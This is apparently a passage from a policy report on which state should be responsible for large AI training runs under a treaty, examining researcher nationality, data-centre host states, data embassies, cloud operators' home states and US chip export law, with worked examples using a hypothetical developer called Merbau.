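Some export rules depend on this link. China's Ministry of Commerce, in *公布对稀土相关技术实施出口管制的决定* (2025), restricted the export of technology for mining and processing rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. It defined exporters as Chinese citizens and organisations, plus every person and organisation inside China. Because the definition covers people by nationality as well as by territory, a Chinese engineer who had emigrated could still be an exporter. Beijing suspended the notice a month later, during trade talks with Washington.

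The United States uses citizenship differently in its *deemed export* rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. If an engineer in California explains a controlled chip-making process to a visiting Chinese colleague, the employer may need the same licence as for sending the plans to China. The rule does not apply to foreigners with permanent residence or asylum in the United States, or to published research. A related rule covers similar disclosures in other countries.

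Under the American rule, jurisdiction is based on the place or the technology, and the listener's nationality determines only which country counts as the destination. The rule would not make China responsible for a Chinese citizen's work in California. The employer must get a licence, and the US government enforces that requirement.

Travel limits apply directly to individuals. The two Manus founders are the clearest AI example. Before that case, in early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports. Official advice, a company holding employees' passports and a legal exit ban are different restrictions, and the public evidence does not show how many AI workers face any of them.

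An exit ban keeps a person where the state's police can enforce its rules, which nationality alone does not do. It also restricts a basic freedom, the right to leave any country. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, protects that right for everyone, subject to limits that are set by law and necessary for purposes such as national security. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it. If an AI treaty made a state answer for everything its researchers did abroad, that state would have a new reason to stop them from leaving.

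### What a rule about staff could reach

Most proposals for limiting AI training are based on the amount of computing used, but a model's capability also depends on knowledge that researchers can carry in their heads. Suppose a treaty covers training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Merbau plans a run of 2 × 10²⁶. If its London team then finds a method that achieves the same result with a quarter of the computing, the run falls to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the treaty no longer covers it. The team may have made the discovery with a whiteboard and a few small experiments, which a data-centre inspector would never see.

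A rule about staff could require the researchers to report such a method, or forbid them to take it to a developer that refuses inspection. It could also cover companies that don't train their own large models. Zhou attributes much of Manus's value to its algorithms, system architecture and ability to coordinate several models. Many of the people who know how to build such a system could take that knowledge to another company without moving any chips.

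It is difficult to decide which state should apply the rule. Suppose Merbau's London team has 20 researchers: seven British, five Chinese, four Indian, two German, and two who are both British and French. If every state regulated its own nationals, five governments would have authority over parts of one experiment. China could order its five citizens to stop while the other 15 carried on. If the treaty instead assigned the whole team to the state with the most nationals on it, the United Kingdom would be responsible. But if three of the British-only researchers resigned and Merbau replaced them with Chinese researchers, responsibility would pass to China, even though the work and the building had stayed the same.

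Dual nationality makes this worse. British law might require one of the British-French researchers to show an inspector the training method while French law forbade it. A treaty could specify which citizenship counts, but existing rules differ on this. For most civilian technology, the US deemed export rule uses a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so a researcher who left Iran and became Canadian counts as Canadian. US rules on military technology count every citizenship the person holds or has held, so the same researcher's Iranian citizenship would count too. Employers would have to collect information about their researchers' citizenship, and some would avoid hiring people from the strictest states.

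Nationality therefore seems too unstable a basis for deciding which state is responsible for a whole developer. It works better as a supplementary basis for prosecuting acts that a treaty defines and every member forbids. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires its members to extend their criminal law to their nationals abroad. Under a similar rule, a British researcher who helped with a secret training run in a state outside the treaty could be prosecuted in the UK, whichever government was responsible for the company.

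### How long may the old state hold on?

The argument for letting a former home state keep its authority is that a developer can move to evade its rules. If Merbau could escape a training limit by registering a new company abroad and copying its weights there, the strictest states would lose their developers first. China's government had reason to see Manus as such a case. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore think tank, Beijing treated the start-up as an AI capability of Chinese origin, not just a company for sale.

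In Singapore, opposition member of parliament Andre Low said Manus seemed to have taken advantage of the country's business environment, the Financial Times reported in *Will Chinese companies still move to Singapore after Manus crackdown?*. In 2024 a former prime minister had welcomed Chinese companies as long as they were open about their origins.

Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told AFP that Beijing regards a company as strategically Chinese if its technology, founders or talent are Chinese, wherever it is incorporated. The objection to this test is that a company can replace its directors and owners but can't change where its first product was written. Other states could also make claims based on origin. The United States might claim a Paris laboratory whose founders learned their methods at an American company, and France might claim an American laboratory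 whose chief scientist trained in France. Several governments could then hold permanent claims over the same developer.

Such claims may also bring departures forward. Lee thought that Chinese founders now had to choose between growing at home and genuinely relocating even sooner. The home state has much less to regulate when a founder leaves with an idea and two colleagues than when one leaves with a finished model. Quartz cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese agencies had also told prominent AI companies to refuse American investment unless it was cleared in advance, which makes staying less attractive to some founders.

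Evasion is enough of a problem to justify giving the old state some continuing authority, but the Manus order is a poor precedent for a treaty because it had no stated reasons or time limit. Export rules are easier to limit because they apply to an identifiable transfer. A treaty could keep the old state responsible for models and unpublished methods that existed when the developer left, until the new state had inspected them and formally accepted responsibility. After that, the old state could still punish an unlawful export, but it could not claim everything the company went on to build. Without this limit, the new state would have little reason to accept responsibility for a company that another government could still order its owners to give up.

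## The state where the data centre stands

A data centre is much harder to move than a company. Merbau's owners could re-register the business abroad within weeks, but the building in Malaysia would stay where it is, along with its grid connection and cooling plant. Drafters could therefore make the host state responsible for whatever runs on its territory and worry less about who the developer is.

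### Why location is attractive

The owner of a large AI site can hardly hide it from the local authorities, because the site needs land, building permits and a great deal of electricity. A site that draws 100 megawatts uses about as much power as 80,000 American homes, and the newest sites draw many times that. Outsiders can also find many of these sites. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, does so partly through satellite images and public permits.

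Malaysia can also act on what it finds without asking another government. Its officials can enter the building, count the chips, question the technicians and cut the power. Under a due diligence standard, Malaysia would therefore have few excuses for letting a forbidden run continue.

The host state has leverage before construction begins, because delay is expensive for the developer. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 per cent of its total value. If Malaysia made regular inspection a condition of the building permit, most developers would presumably accept it rather than wait a year for a permit elsewhere.

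Host states have their own reasons to want to know what their data centres are running. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. An attack on the American operator's site would cause damage in Malaysia.

### Where the computing is

A rule based on location would make some governments answer for far more than others. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The estimate measures the power of the chips and comes mainly from customs records. These records are useful because, as *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains, nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns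 bare silicon into a usable part. The same article gives the United States 78 per cent of the computing power added in the first half of 2026. China's share is about 18 per cent by number of chips, but many of its chips are weaker models.

A count of data centres is much less useful. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 5,427 in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. But most data centres run websites and business software, which a treaty on AI training would not cover.

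A third count, in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), covers only very large AI sites. Epoch AI knew of more than 60 in July 2026, some running and some under construction, and only three of the top 60 were in China. The sites' combined capacity is equivalent to about 12 million of Nvidia's H100 chip, which researchers use as a unit of computing power. That is roughly 27 per cent of the AI computing deployed worldwide, but the share running in them must be smaller because some are unfinished. Most AI computing is therefore at sites this count leaves out, many of them presumably smaller and harder to spot.

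On these figures, a pure host-state rule would make the United States answer for nearly three quarters of the world's AI computing. The choice of rule would often make no difference there, because the developer and the operator are also American. The disputes would be about the remaining quarter, and about foreign developers who rent machines in the United States. The rule would also be weak if the United States stayed out of the treaty, because most AI computing would then fall outside the treaty, even when the developer using the machines came from a member state.

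### What the host may not know

A government does not control machines just because they are on its soil. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, mapped the positions that countries hold in the AI supply chain, both by where firms have their headquarters and by where the work takes place. Vietnam's territory hosts four positions, while Vietnamese firms are linked to only one. Switzerland has nine positions through its firms and one on its territory. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither the location of a firm's headquarters nor the location of the work establishes government control on its own.

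A host state may not know who the tenant is, since most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes. The Malaysian authorities have files on the property firm that owns the building and on the operator's local subsidiary. But Merbau's contract is with the operator, or perhaps with a reseller in a fourth country, and no Malaysian agency has to see it. Even the operator can be hard to identify from outside. Richardson and colleagues found no named operator for 53 per cent of the data-centre projects in their sample, although they had only public sources and the host governments may know more.

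An inspector who visits the data centre cannot tell by looking whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. The operator's records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which is enough to estimate the most computing a training run could have used. But they may not show what the customer trained, especially if the customer encrypts its data and the contract forbids the operator to look.

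The finished weights are even harder to track. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about one terabyte. Merbau could copy it to another country in under 15 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Malaysia could not stop the model by sealing the data centre the next morning, because the copy would already be running elsewhere.

Chips can leave too, although they are easier to count than files. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, relies on a gap between two sets of customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Such gaps can have innocent causes, so the figures alone do not prove smuggling. But if smuggling does explain the gap, Malaysian records missed most of the trade.

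A host state may also lack expertise, since a planning office can approve a substation without employing anyone who can judge a safety plan for a new model. A small host could borrow inspectors from a treaty body, and probably should, but it would still have to decide for itself whether to shut the site. It might hesitate for fear of losing developers. A Carnegie Endowment paper estimates that companies should be willing to pay at least double American power prices to open a site one year sooner. That gives a host leverage, but a developer that values speed so highly will avoid a country that has stopped a training run before. The same paper describes Gulf states as offering energy and capital to attract developers, so a host that is strict about inspections has competitors.

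A treaty could still oblige the host state to register large sites, admit inspectors and stop a run on request. Malaysia can carry out those duties, but it has no dependable way to get the information it would need to answer for Merbau's whole safety record.

### When the host agrees to stay out

Some governments have agreed to give up part of even this limited power. A *data embassy* is a data centre in one country that operates under the legal control of another. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the first to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg. Estonia wanted copies of essential state databases, such as its population and land registers, to survive an attack on its territory, so it put them in a data centre belonging to the Luxembourg government.

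The agreement protects the Estonian premises much as diplomatic law protects an embassy. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission, and they may not search or seize the servers. Estonia keeps authority over its data. The room is still part of Luxembourg, just as an embassy is part of the country it stands in, but Luxembourg has given up enforcement there.

Barring Luxembourg from inspecting a backup of the Estonian land register does little harm. Giving a training cluster the same immunity would be more serious, because the only government able to shut it down would have promised not to enter.

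Saudi Arabia has proposed allowing data centres on its territory to operate under foreign law. Its communications regulator consulted on a draft Global AI Hub Law for a month from 14 April 2025, according to Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law*. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains that a hub could be a whole data centre or a physically isolated, clearly marked section of one, so one building could contain rooms under several countries' laws.

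DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) sets out who would run each of the three kinds of hub. The draft law calls the foreign state behind a private or extended hub the "guest country".

| Hub | Who runs it | Whose law applies | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | The guest country alone | The guest country's | Seems to depend on its agreement with Saudi Arabia |
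| Extended | An authorised company, for itself or for customers | The guest country's | Seems to depend on the same kind of agreement |
| Virtual | A local service provider | A foreign state's, for the customers' data | Saudi officials presumably keep access to the premises, but not free access to the data |

The extended hub could matter most for AI training. Suppose Malaysia passed a similar law and the American operator turned its site into an extended hub with the United States as guest country. An inspector who wanted to see Merbau's training logs might then need permission from the US government, even though the machines were near Kuala Lumpur.

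The Saudi draft is meant to attract investment by assuring foreign customers that their data can stay under their own country's jurisdiction, according to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty*. The draft mainly covers data and, despite its title, does not regulate AI. It is unclear how it would treat a training run, which is a use of chips. A developer could at least argue that model weights are data and should fall under foreign law.

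The draft is not in force. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* described it in 2026 as not yet enacted, and the government does not appear to have adopted it by early December.

An AI treaty could forbid members to exempt large AI sites from inspection, or allow exemptions only if the guest country took over the host's duties for the site. Governments that want the investment would accept the second option more readily, and it makes some sense because the state that keeps inspectors out would have to answer for the site. This option would fail if the guest country were outside the treaty, so members would have to refuse exemptions to non-members.

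### The American campus in Abu Dhabi

The United States and the United Arab Emirates have divided control of a large site without giving it the status of an embassy. In May 2025 the two governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, which the U.S. Department of Commerce (2025) called the largest such deployment outside the United States. The Emirati AI company G42 is building it. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) names OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as G42's partners. In late October 2026 EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave 2026 as the date for the first 200 megawatts, or 4 per cent of the planned capacity.

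The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in a statement published by Verdict that American companies are to operate the data centres. Semiconductor Digest reported that the arrangement reserves the computing power for the largest American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. Both governments are to work on "know your customer" checks, which require a seller to establish who is really buying. The Emirates has promised to prevent anyone from diverting the technology.

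The Bureau of Industry and Security clarified the licensing requirements in July 2026 with a rule published in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. Advanced AI chips sent to the Emirates still need an American licence unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list covers Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and certain US-headquartered AI companies and their subsidiaries. Emirati state-owned corporations do not count as government agencies, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. The bureau also has an export control officer in the country who works with the local authorities.

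G42 and Core42 must apply to the bureau to stay on the list if they have not become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The rule's preamble does not explain what would make them American. Registering in Delaware, moving the head office to the United States and selling a majority stake to American investors would each satisfy a different test of corporate nationality. Whichever test applies, the United States is using access to chips to press the host state's leading AI company to change its home state.

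Critics doubt that the safeguards will work. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports their fear that G42's computing power could end up being rented to Beijing. A Chinese customer could use the chips without moving them out of Abu Dhabi, so preventing this depends mostly on the customer checks.

The arrangement is a useful precedent because it assigns separate jobs to separate parties. The Emirates supplies the land and power and can still withdraw them. American firms run the machines, and the American government decides who can receive new chips. But the terms are meant to keep chips and computing away from the wrong customers. Neither the announcement nor the July rule specifies which government would have to stop an approved American developer that trained a dangerous model in Abu Dhabi.

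### One run in three countries

So far each training run has had a single host state. But developers can spread a run over sites in several countries if they reduce the data traffic between the chips.

In the simplest method, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data. After every step, the sites share their changes and average them so the copies stay identical. For the model with 500 billion weights, the changes would fill about one terabyte. If a step took ten seconds, each site would have to send 800 gigabits a second continuously, which is a heavy load for a link between countries.

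In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site takes hundreds of training steps before exchanging data with the others. With 500 steps between exchanges, the average traffic in the example falls to 1.6 gigabits a second, which an ordinary commercial connection can carry. The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make training somewhat less efficient. A year later the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines spread over three continents. That run used roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the amounts most treaty proposals would cover, but it showed that training across borders is technically feasible.

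Suppose a treaty requires a host state to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP at a site on its territory. Merbau rents 60,000 chips across three countries for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what an H100 can sustain in training. The 25,000 chips in Malaysia therefore perform 25,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶), or about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

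| Site | Chips | FLOP in 100 days | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 25,000 | 8.6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Indonesia | 20,000 | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Thailand | 15,000 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Whole run | 60,000 | 2.07 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

Even if all three host governments were perfectly diligent, the run would go unreported under the treaty, because none of them has anything to report, although the run is more than twice the threshold.

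Applying the threshold to the model instead of the site would solve this. An aggregation rule could count all computing used to train a model towards one total, wherever it takes place and whichever company in the developer's group pays for it. Computing from an earlier run would also count if the new run starts from that run's weights. Otherwise, Merbau could train for 40 days, stop, and resume with its recorded total reset to zero. Merbau would have to declare the planned total and list the sites before it started, and every host would receive the same declaration.

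A dishonest developer would not declare. Hosts would therefore need a lower threshold for reporting each customer's compute at each site, so that the treaty's secretariat could add up the parts of a run. If that threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could keep a run of 10²⁶ FLOP out of the reports only by dividing it among at least 11 sites. All three of Merbau's sites would exceed the threshold, so the secretariat would receive three reports naming the same customer, with a total of 2.07 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

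Merbau could still rent each site through a different shell company, so operators would have to identify the corporate group behind each customer as well as the company named in the contract. A lower threshold also covers more harmless work, which costs money to check. US export rules already contain a provision on linked data centres, but a treaty would need a version that several governments could apply together.

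If the host with the largest share of the computing took the lead, a developer could choose its lead state by changing where it rents chips. Malaysia has the largest share here, at 42 per cent, but Merbau could make Indonesia the lead state by renting 2,600 fewer chips in Malaysia and 2,600 more in Indonesia. It seems safer to make each host answer for its own site and to use some other test to choose the state that answers for the whole run.

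The need for another ground is even clearer if only Malaysia has joined the treaty. Its officials would see 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and could not demand records from Indonesia or Thailand. They could bar Merbau from using the Malaysian site until it disclosed the rest of the run. If the same American operator ran all three sites, they could instead ask it for its billing records, which would show the whole run.

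## The cloud operator's home state

Malaysia could only ask the American operator for its billing records from Indonesia and Thailand, but the United States, as the operator's home state, could order the company to produce them.

The Malaysian site probably belongs to a subsidiary incorporated in Malaysia, so an American law would put the duty on the parent company and make it answer for every subsidiary it controls. Large cloud companies run billing and customer accounts through central systems, so the parent's staff in Seattle could carry out the order themselves.

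Any state with large cloud companies can use this method. Richardson and colleagues note that both the United States and China have laws compelling their companies to give data to the government, wherever the companies store it.

### Four jobs for a cloud company

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) contains an early proposal for using this power. It compares cloud companies to banks, which must check their customers' identities, and to airlines, which keep passenger records and sometimes have to refuse boarding. It suggests four roles for cloud companies. As a securer, Merbau's operator would protect the model weights from theft. As a record keeper, it would log how much computing Merbau used and which real company was behind the account. As a verifier, it would check those facts against what Merbau had declared, and as an enforcer, it would refuse service if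 Merbau broke the rules.

The operator could do much of this with data it already has, although a bill alone gives only an upper limit on the compute used. Merbau rented 25,000 chips in Malaysia for 100 days. If each chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a training run could have used up to 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over a threshold of 10²⁶. But chips rarely run at full speed in training, and technical data on their actual speed would lower the estimate to the true figure of 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is under the threshold.

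Heim and colleagues thought operators could probably also tell training from ordinary use of a finished model without reading the customer's code. Operators could not tell what data Merbau had trained on, or whether it had run a particular safety test. An operator can therefore help enforce a limit on the size of training runs, but a treaty that requires specific tests would still need inspectors at the developer.

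Enforcement can also end record keeping. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, suggests that renting to Chinese companies may let the US government see what they are doing. An operator that cuts off Merbau can no longer provide that information, and Merbau can rent from a company based elsewhere. Tan reports that the Chinese company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 advanced Nvidia chips. An order to American cloud companies would not affect that deal. Heim and colleagues accepted that their scheme depended on many countries adopting it.

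Some leading developers run their own data centres. The proposal covers them too, so that a company could not escape it by claiming to have no customer. But because the operator and the developer are the same company or group, the operator's home state usually adds no government that could act.

### The American rule that stalled

The United States came close to imposing several of these duties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January, would have required American sellers of infrastructure as a service, and their foreign resellers, to verify their foreign customers' identities.

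The sellers would also have had to report any deal with a foreign customer that could lead to the training of a large model useful for malicious hacking. They would have had to report only what they knew, but Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a company could not have avoided the duty by deliberately not looking. According to Blank Rome's *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*, the department could also have restricted or banned service to particular foreign customers or countries.

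Business groups objected. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that good cybersecurity practice would prevent more abuse than identity checks, and it wanted the AI provisions put in a separate rule.

As of early December 2026, the bureau does not appear to have finalised or withdrawn the 2024 proposal. The duty to report training runs came from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks came from an order Trump signed in 2021, so they still had a legal basis. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed in March 2025. *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of the department's 2025 agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, mentions a different cloud rule, about products from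 foreign adversaries.

Export law did not fill the gap, because the bureau has held since 2009 that renting out computing is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau control such rentals. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) noted that the Senate and the president still had to approve it, and it does not appear to have become law since. The bureau's November 2026 rule on remote access restricts some rentals, but it does so through licences for the chips.

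IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, criticises the Senate version of the bill for covering only the rental of basic computing infrastructure. A customer could avoid the bill by training the same model on a managed platform, where the cloud company also supplies the software. A treaty that defined operators as narrowly would let Merbau avoid the treaty's reporting rules in the same way.

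### How far American operators reach

The study by Richardson and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much foreign computing a state could reach through its operators. They collected 775 data-centre projects, existing and planned, in 123 countries outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. For each, they recorded the nationality of the company that ran the site or sold cloud services from it, where they could identify it. Because few projects publish their chip counts, they weighted the results by investment, which came to $360 billion, so a $5 billion campus counts as much as 50 sites costing $100 million each.

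| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Local, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies' share of projects is much higher by value than by number because their projects were larger on average. Chinese companies ran 6 per cent of projects outside China, but these made up only 1 per cent of the value. All the investment that the study could link to an American or Chinese operator was American in 26 countries and Chinese in eight.

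Richardson and colleagues then estimated the American share of all computing. They took a figure of 54 per cent from another source for the capacity inside the United States and added 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent, which gives 76 per cent. For AI data centres the result is 80 per cent, because American companies operate 56 per cent of those abroad, measured by investment.

These percentages are imprecise. Investment is a poor proxy for computing power because land and labour costs vary by country and big buyers get discounts. Chinese projects are under-reported, which probably makes the American share too high. Missing data on operators may make it too low. The American share stays at 48 per cent if none of the unattributed investment has an American operator, and rises to 84 per cent if all of it does.

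Their search was also likely to favour government-backed sites over ordinary commercial ones, because they asked an AI search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects". Their list of American operators includes Equinix, which mainly leases space and power to companies that bring their own machines. The United States could order Equinix to shut a customer out of the building, but Equinix would have few records of what the customer's chips had been used for.

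### When two governments give the operator opposite orders

The best-known dispute over data abroad began in December 2013, when an American judge issued a warrant for emails in a drugs investigation. Microsoft stored the emails in Dublin, but its staff in the United States could retrieve them. The government argued that the warrant did not apply abroad because Microsoft would hand over the emails in America. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled in its favor. The judges held that the 1986 statute behind the warrant covered only the United States, and that the invasion of the customer's privacy would happen in Ireland.

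The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress settled the question a month later by passing the CLOUD Act. A provider under American jurisdiction must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether it keeps the data in the United States or abroad. The Court then dismissed the case because nothing was left to decide.

The act supports criminal investigations, so prosecutors could use it to obtain Merbau's records only if a secret training run were a crime under American law. A treaty would therefore need domestic legislation that makes such runs a crime. The act also doesn't let anyone order an operator to stop serving a customer.

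Other governments have passed laws that restrict compliance with such orders. Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data has force in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since 2021, forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval.

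Suppose Merbau moves its run to the American operator's site in Frankfurt, and the United States has made secret training a crime. The operator could become trapped as follows:

1. An American prosecutor suspects an unreported run and gets a warrant for Merbau's account records.
2. The operator's head office can retrieve the records from Seattle. It therefore controls them, and the CLOUD Act applies.
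3. The records name the engineers who logged in, so they contain personal data, which EU law protects.
4. Article 48 calls for an international agreement, such as a treaty under which the prosecutor asks German authorities to collect the evidence. That can take many months, and the run will be over by then, so the prosecutor relies on the warrant alone.
5. The operator asks an American court to cancel the warrant. The CLOUD Act has a special procedure for conflicts with countries that have a data agreement with Washington, such as the United Kingdom and Australia, but Germany has none. The judge can still weigh Germany's interests, and decides that the investigation matters more.
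6. If the operator hands over the records, German regulators can fine it up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or $4 billion for a company with sales of $100 billion. If it refuses, the American court can hold it in contempt and keep fining it until it obeys.

The conflict may not arise, because the regulation allows transfers on some other grounds, including important reasons of public interest. But European data protection authorities interpret these grounds narrowly. Removing the engineers' names might not avoid the conflict either, because the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to guard against some foreign government access to non-personal data since September 2025.

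If the site were in Shanghai, the Chinese law would be harder to work around, because it covers all data, personal or not. The maximum fine is only 5 million yuan, roughly $700,000, but the authorities can also suspend the company's business or revoke its licence. It is unclear whether an international inspectorate would count as a law enforcement agency under Article 36.

These provisions are about data, so orders to cut off a customer raise a separate problem. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services, although neither Microsoft's home state nor Nayara's had imposed the sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. An operator that stopped Merbau's run on American orders might face a similar claim in a Malaysian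 court, and the chips would sit idle in the meantime.

Treaty members could remove most of these conflicts in advance by agreeing that an operator never breaks their data laws by giving listed records to the treaty's inspectors, and that a stop order issued under the treaty overrides the customer's contract. The agreement between the United States and the United Kingdom, in force since 2022, already removes some legal barriers to direct requests for criminal evidence. Such agreements would not protect an operator whose site was in a non-member country.

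### Whether a local owner removes the hook

Supporters of locally owned "sovereign" clouds object to the arrangement because a host state might accept American record keeping to enforce a treaty and then find that the United States used the same access for spying or sanctions. Tan notes that American intelligence law lets the US government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that the company could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French consent. Tan also expects South-East Asian governments to resist customer checks that cost them revenue and extend American authority over infrastructure in their territory.

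Local ownership only partly removes the home state's basis for jurisdiction. Much depends on who can retrieve the records and where else the operator does business.

| Arrangement at the Malaysian site | Can the US obtain records through the operator? | Can the US interrupt service through the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| American company with a Malaysian subsidiary | Yes, if the parent can retrieve them | Yes |
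| Malaysian owner, American company runs the site | Probably, if the American company can retrieve them | Yes, by making that company withdraw |
| Malaysian owner and staff, American cloud software | Usually not | Indirectly, by stopping updates and support |
| Malaysian company with a branch in the US | Possibly, by putting pressure on the branch | Possibly, in the same way |
| Malaysian company with no American software or business | No | No |

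A locally owned cloud company can still receive foreign orders for data, as the French company OVH did. Canadian police wanted information about customers whose data OVH kept in France, Britain and Australia. OVH also does business in Canada, and in September 2025 an Ontario court refused to cancel an order for the information. French officials had warned that handing it over directly would break a French blocking statute, and had offered to help through official channels. OVH went on to challenge the order. Its French ownership had put it in much the same position as Microsoft, with Canada in place of the United States.

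Cutting all these links is hard. Local operators accounted for only 11 per cent of the investment that Richardson and colleagues counted. According to Morrison Foerster, American rules have since November 2026 required a licence for advanced AI chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries, but they exempt qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian cloud company may have to wait for a licence to buy chips that a qualifying American competitor there can buy without one.

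A fully local operator would avoid conflicting orders, but only the Malaysian government could act through it. If Malaysian officials were reluctant to lose a valuable customer, no other government could order the operator to stop the run. A treaty could reduce this risk by requiring each member to impose the same record-keeping duties on operators based in its territory and on operators with sites there.

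It makes less sense to have the operator's home state answer for the developer as well. Merbau could change that state by signing with another cloud company, and the United States would become responsible for thousands of customers whose safety plans it had never seen. The United States could more reasonably answer for whether its own operators kept proper records and obeyed stop orders. Merbau could still avoid American operators by renting from a wholly Malaysian one, but it probably couldn't avoid American chips. Richardson and colleagues found them in every AI project whose processors they could identify.

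## The chip supplier's state

If Merbau moved to a wholly Malaysian cloud company, the United States could no longer give orders to the operator, but it could still regulate the chips. American export law still applies to an advanced chip after it leaves the factory, so a Malaysian owner may need the US government's permission to sell one to a neighbour.

### How American law applies to a chip in Malaysia

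American export law covers *exports* of chips from the United States, *re-exports* from one foreign country to another, and *in-country transfers*, which give a chip a new user or a new use within one foreign country. If a Malaysian company bought American chips for weather forecasting, selling them to a Thai firm would be a re-export. Using them for something else could be an in-country transfer, even if they stayed in the same room.

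Most advanced AI chips never pass through American customs on their way to Malaysia, because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them for Nvidia and other American designers. The United States covers them through the *foreign direct product rule*, which applies American law to a foreign-made item that meets three conditions:

1. The item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or comes from a factory whose essential equipment is.
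2. It meets a technical description, which for AI chips depends mainly on computing power.
3. It is going to a covered destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* set this in January 2025 as "any location worldwide", and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept that scope.

The condition about factory equipment matters most. A British company could design a chip and order it from a Taiwanese factory, and American law could still apply because the factory uses American etching machines. In May 2025 the bureau warned that using Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei could break American export law, because Huawei had probably relied on American software or equipment. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce the warning might be breaking Chinese law.

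The legal basis for such claims is weak. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Communities, the forerunner of the EU, protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and that possessing them does not put a foreign company under American jurisdiction. A Dutch court ordered one firm to deliver its goods, and the administration lifted the measures within five months.

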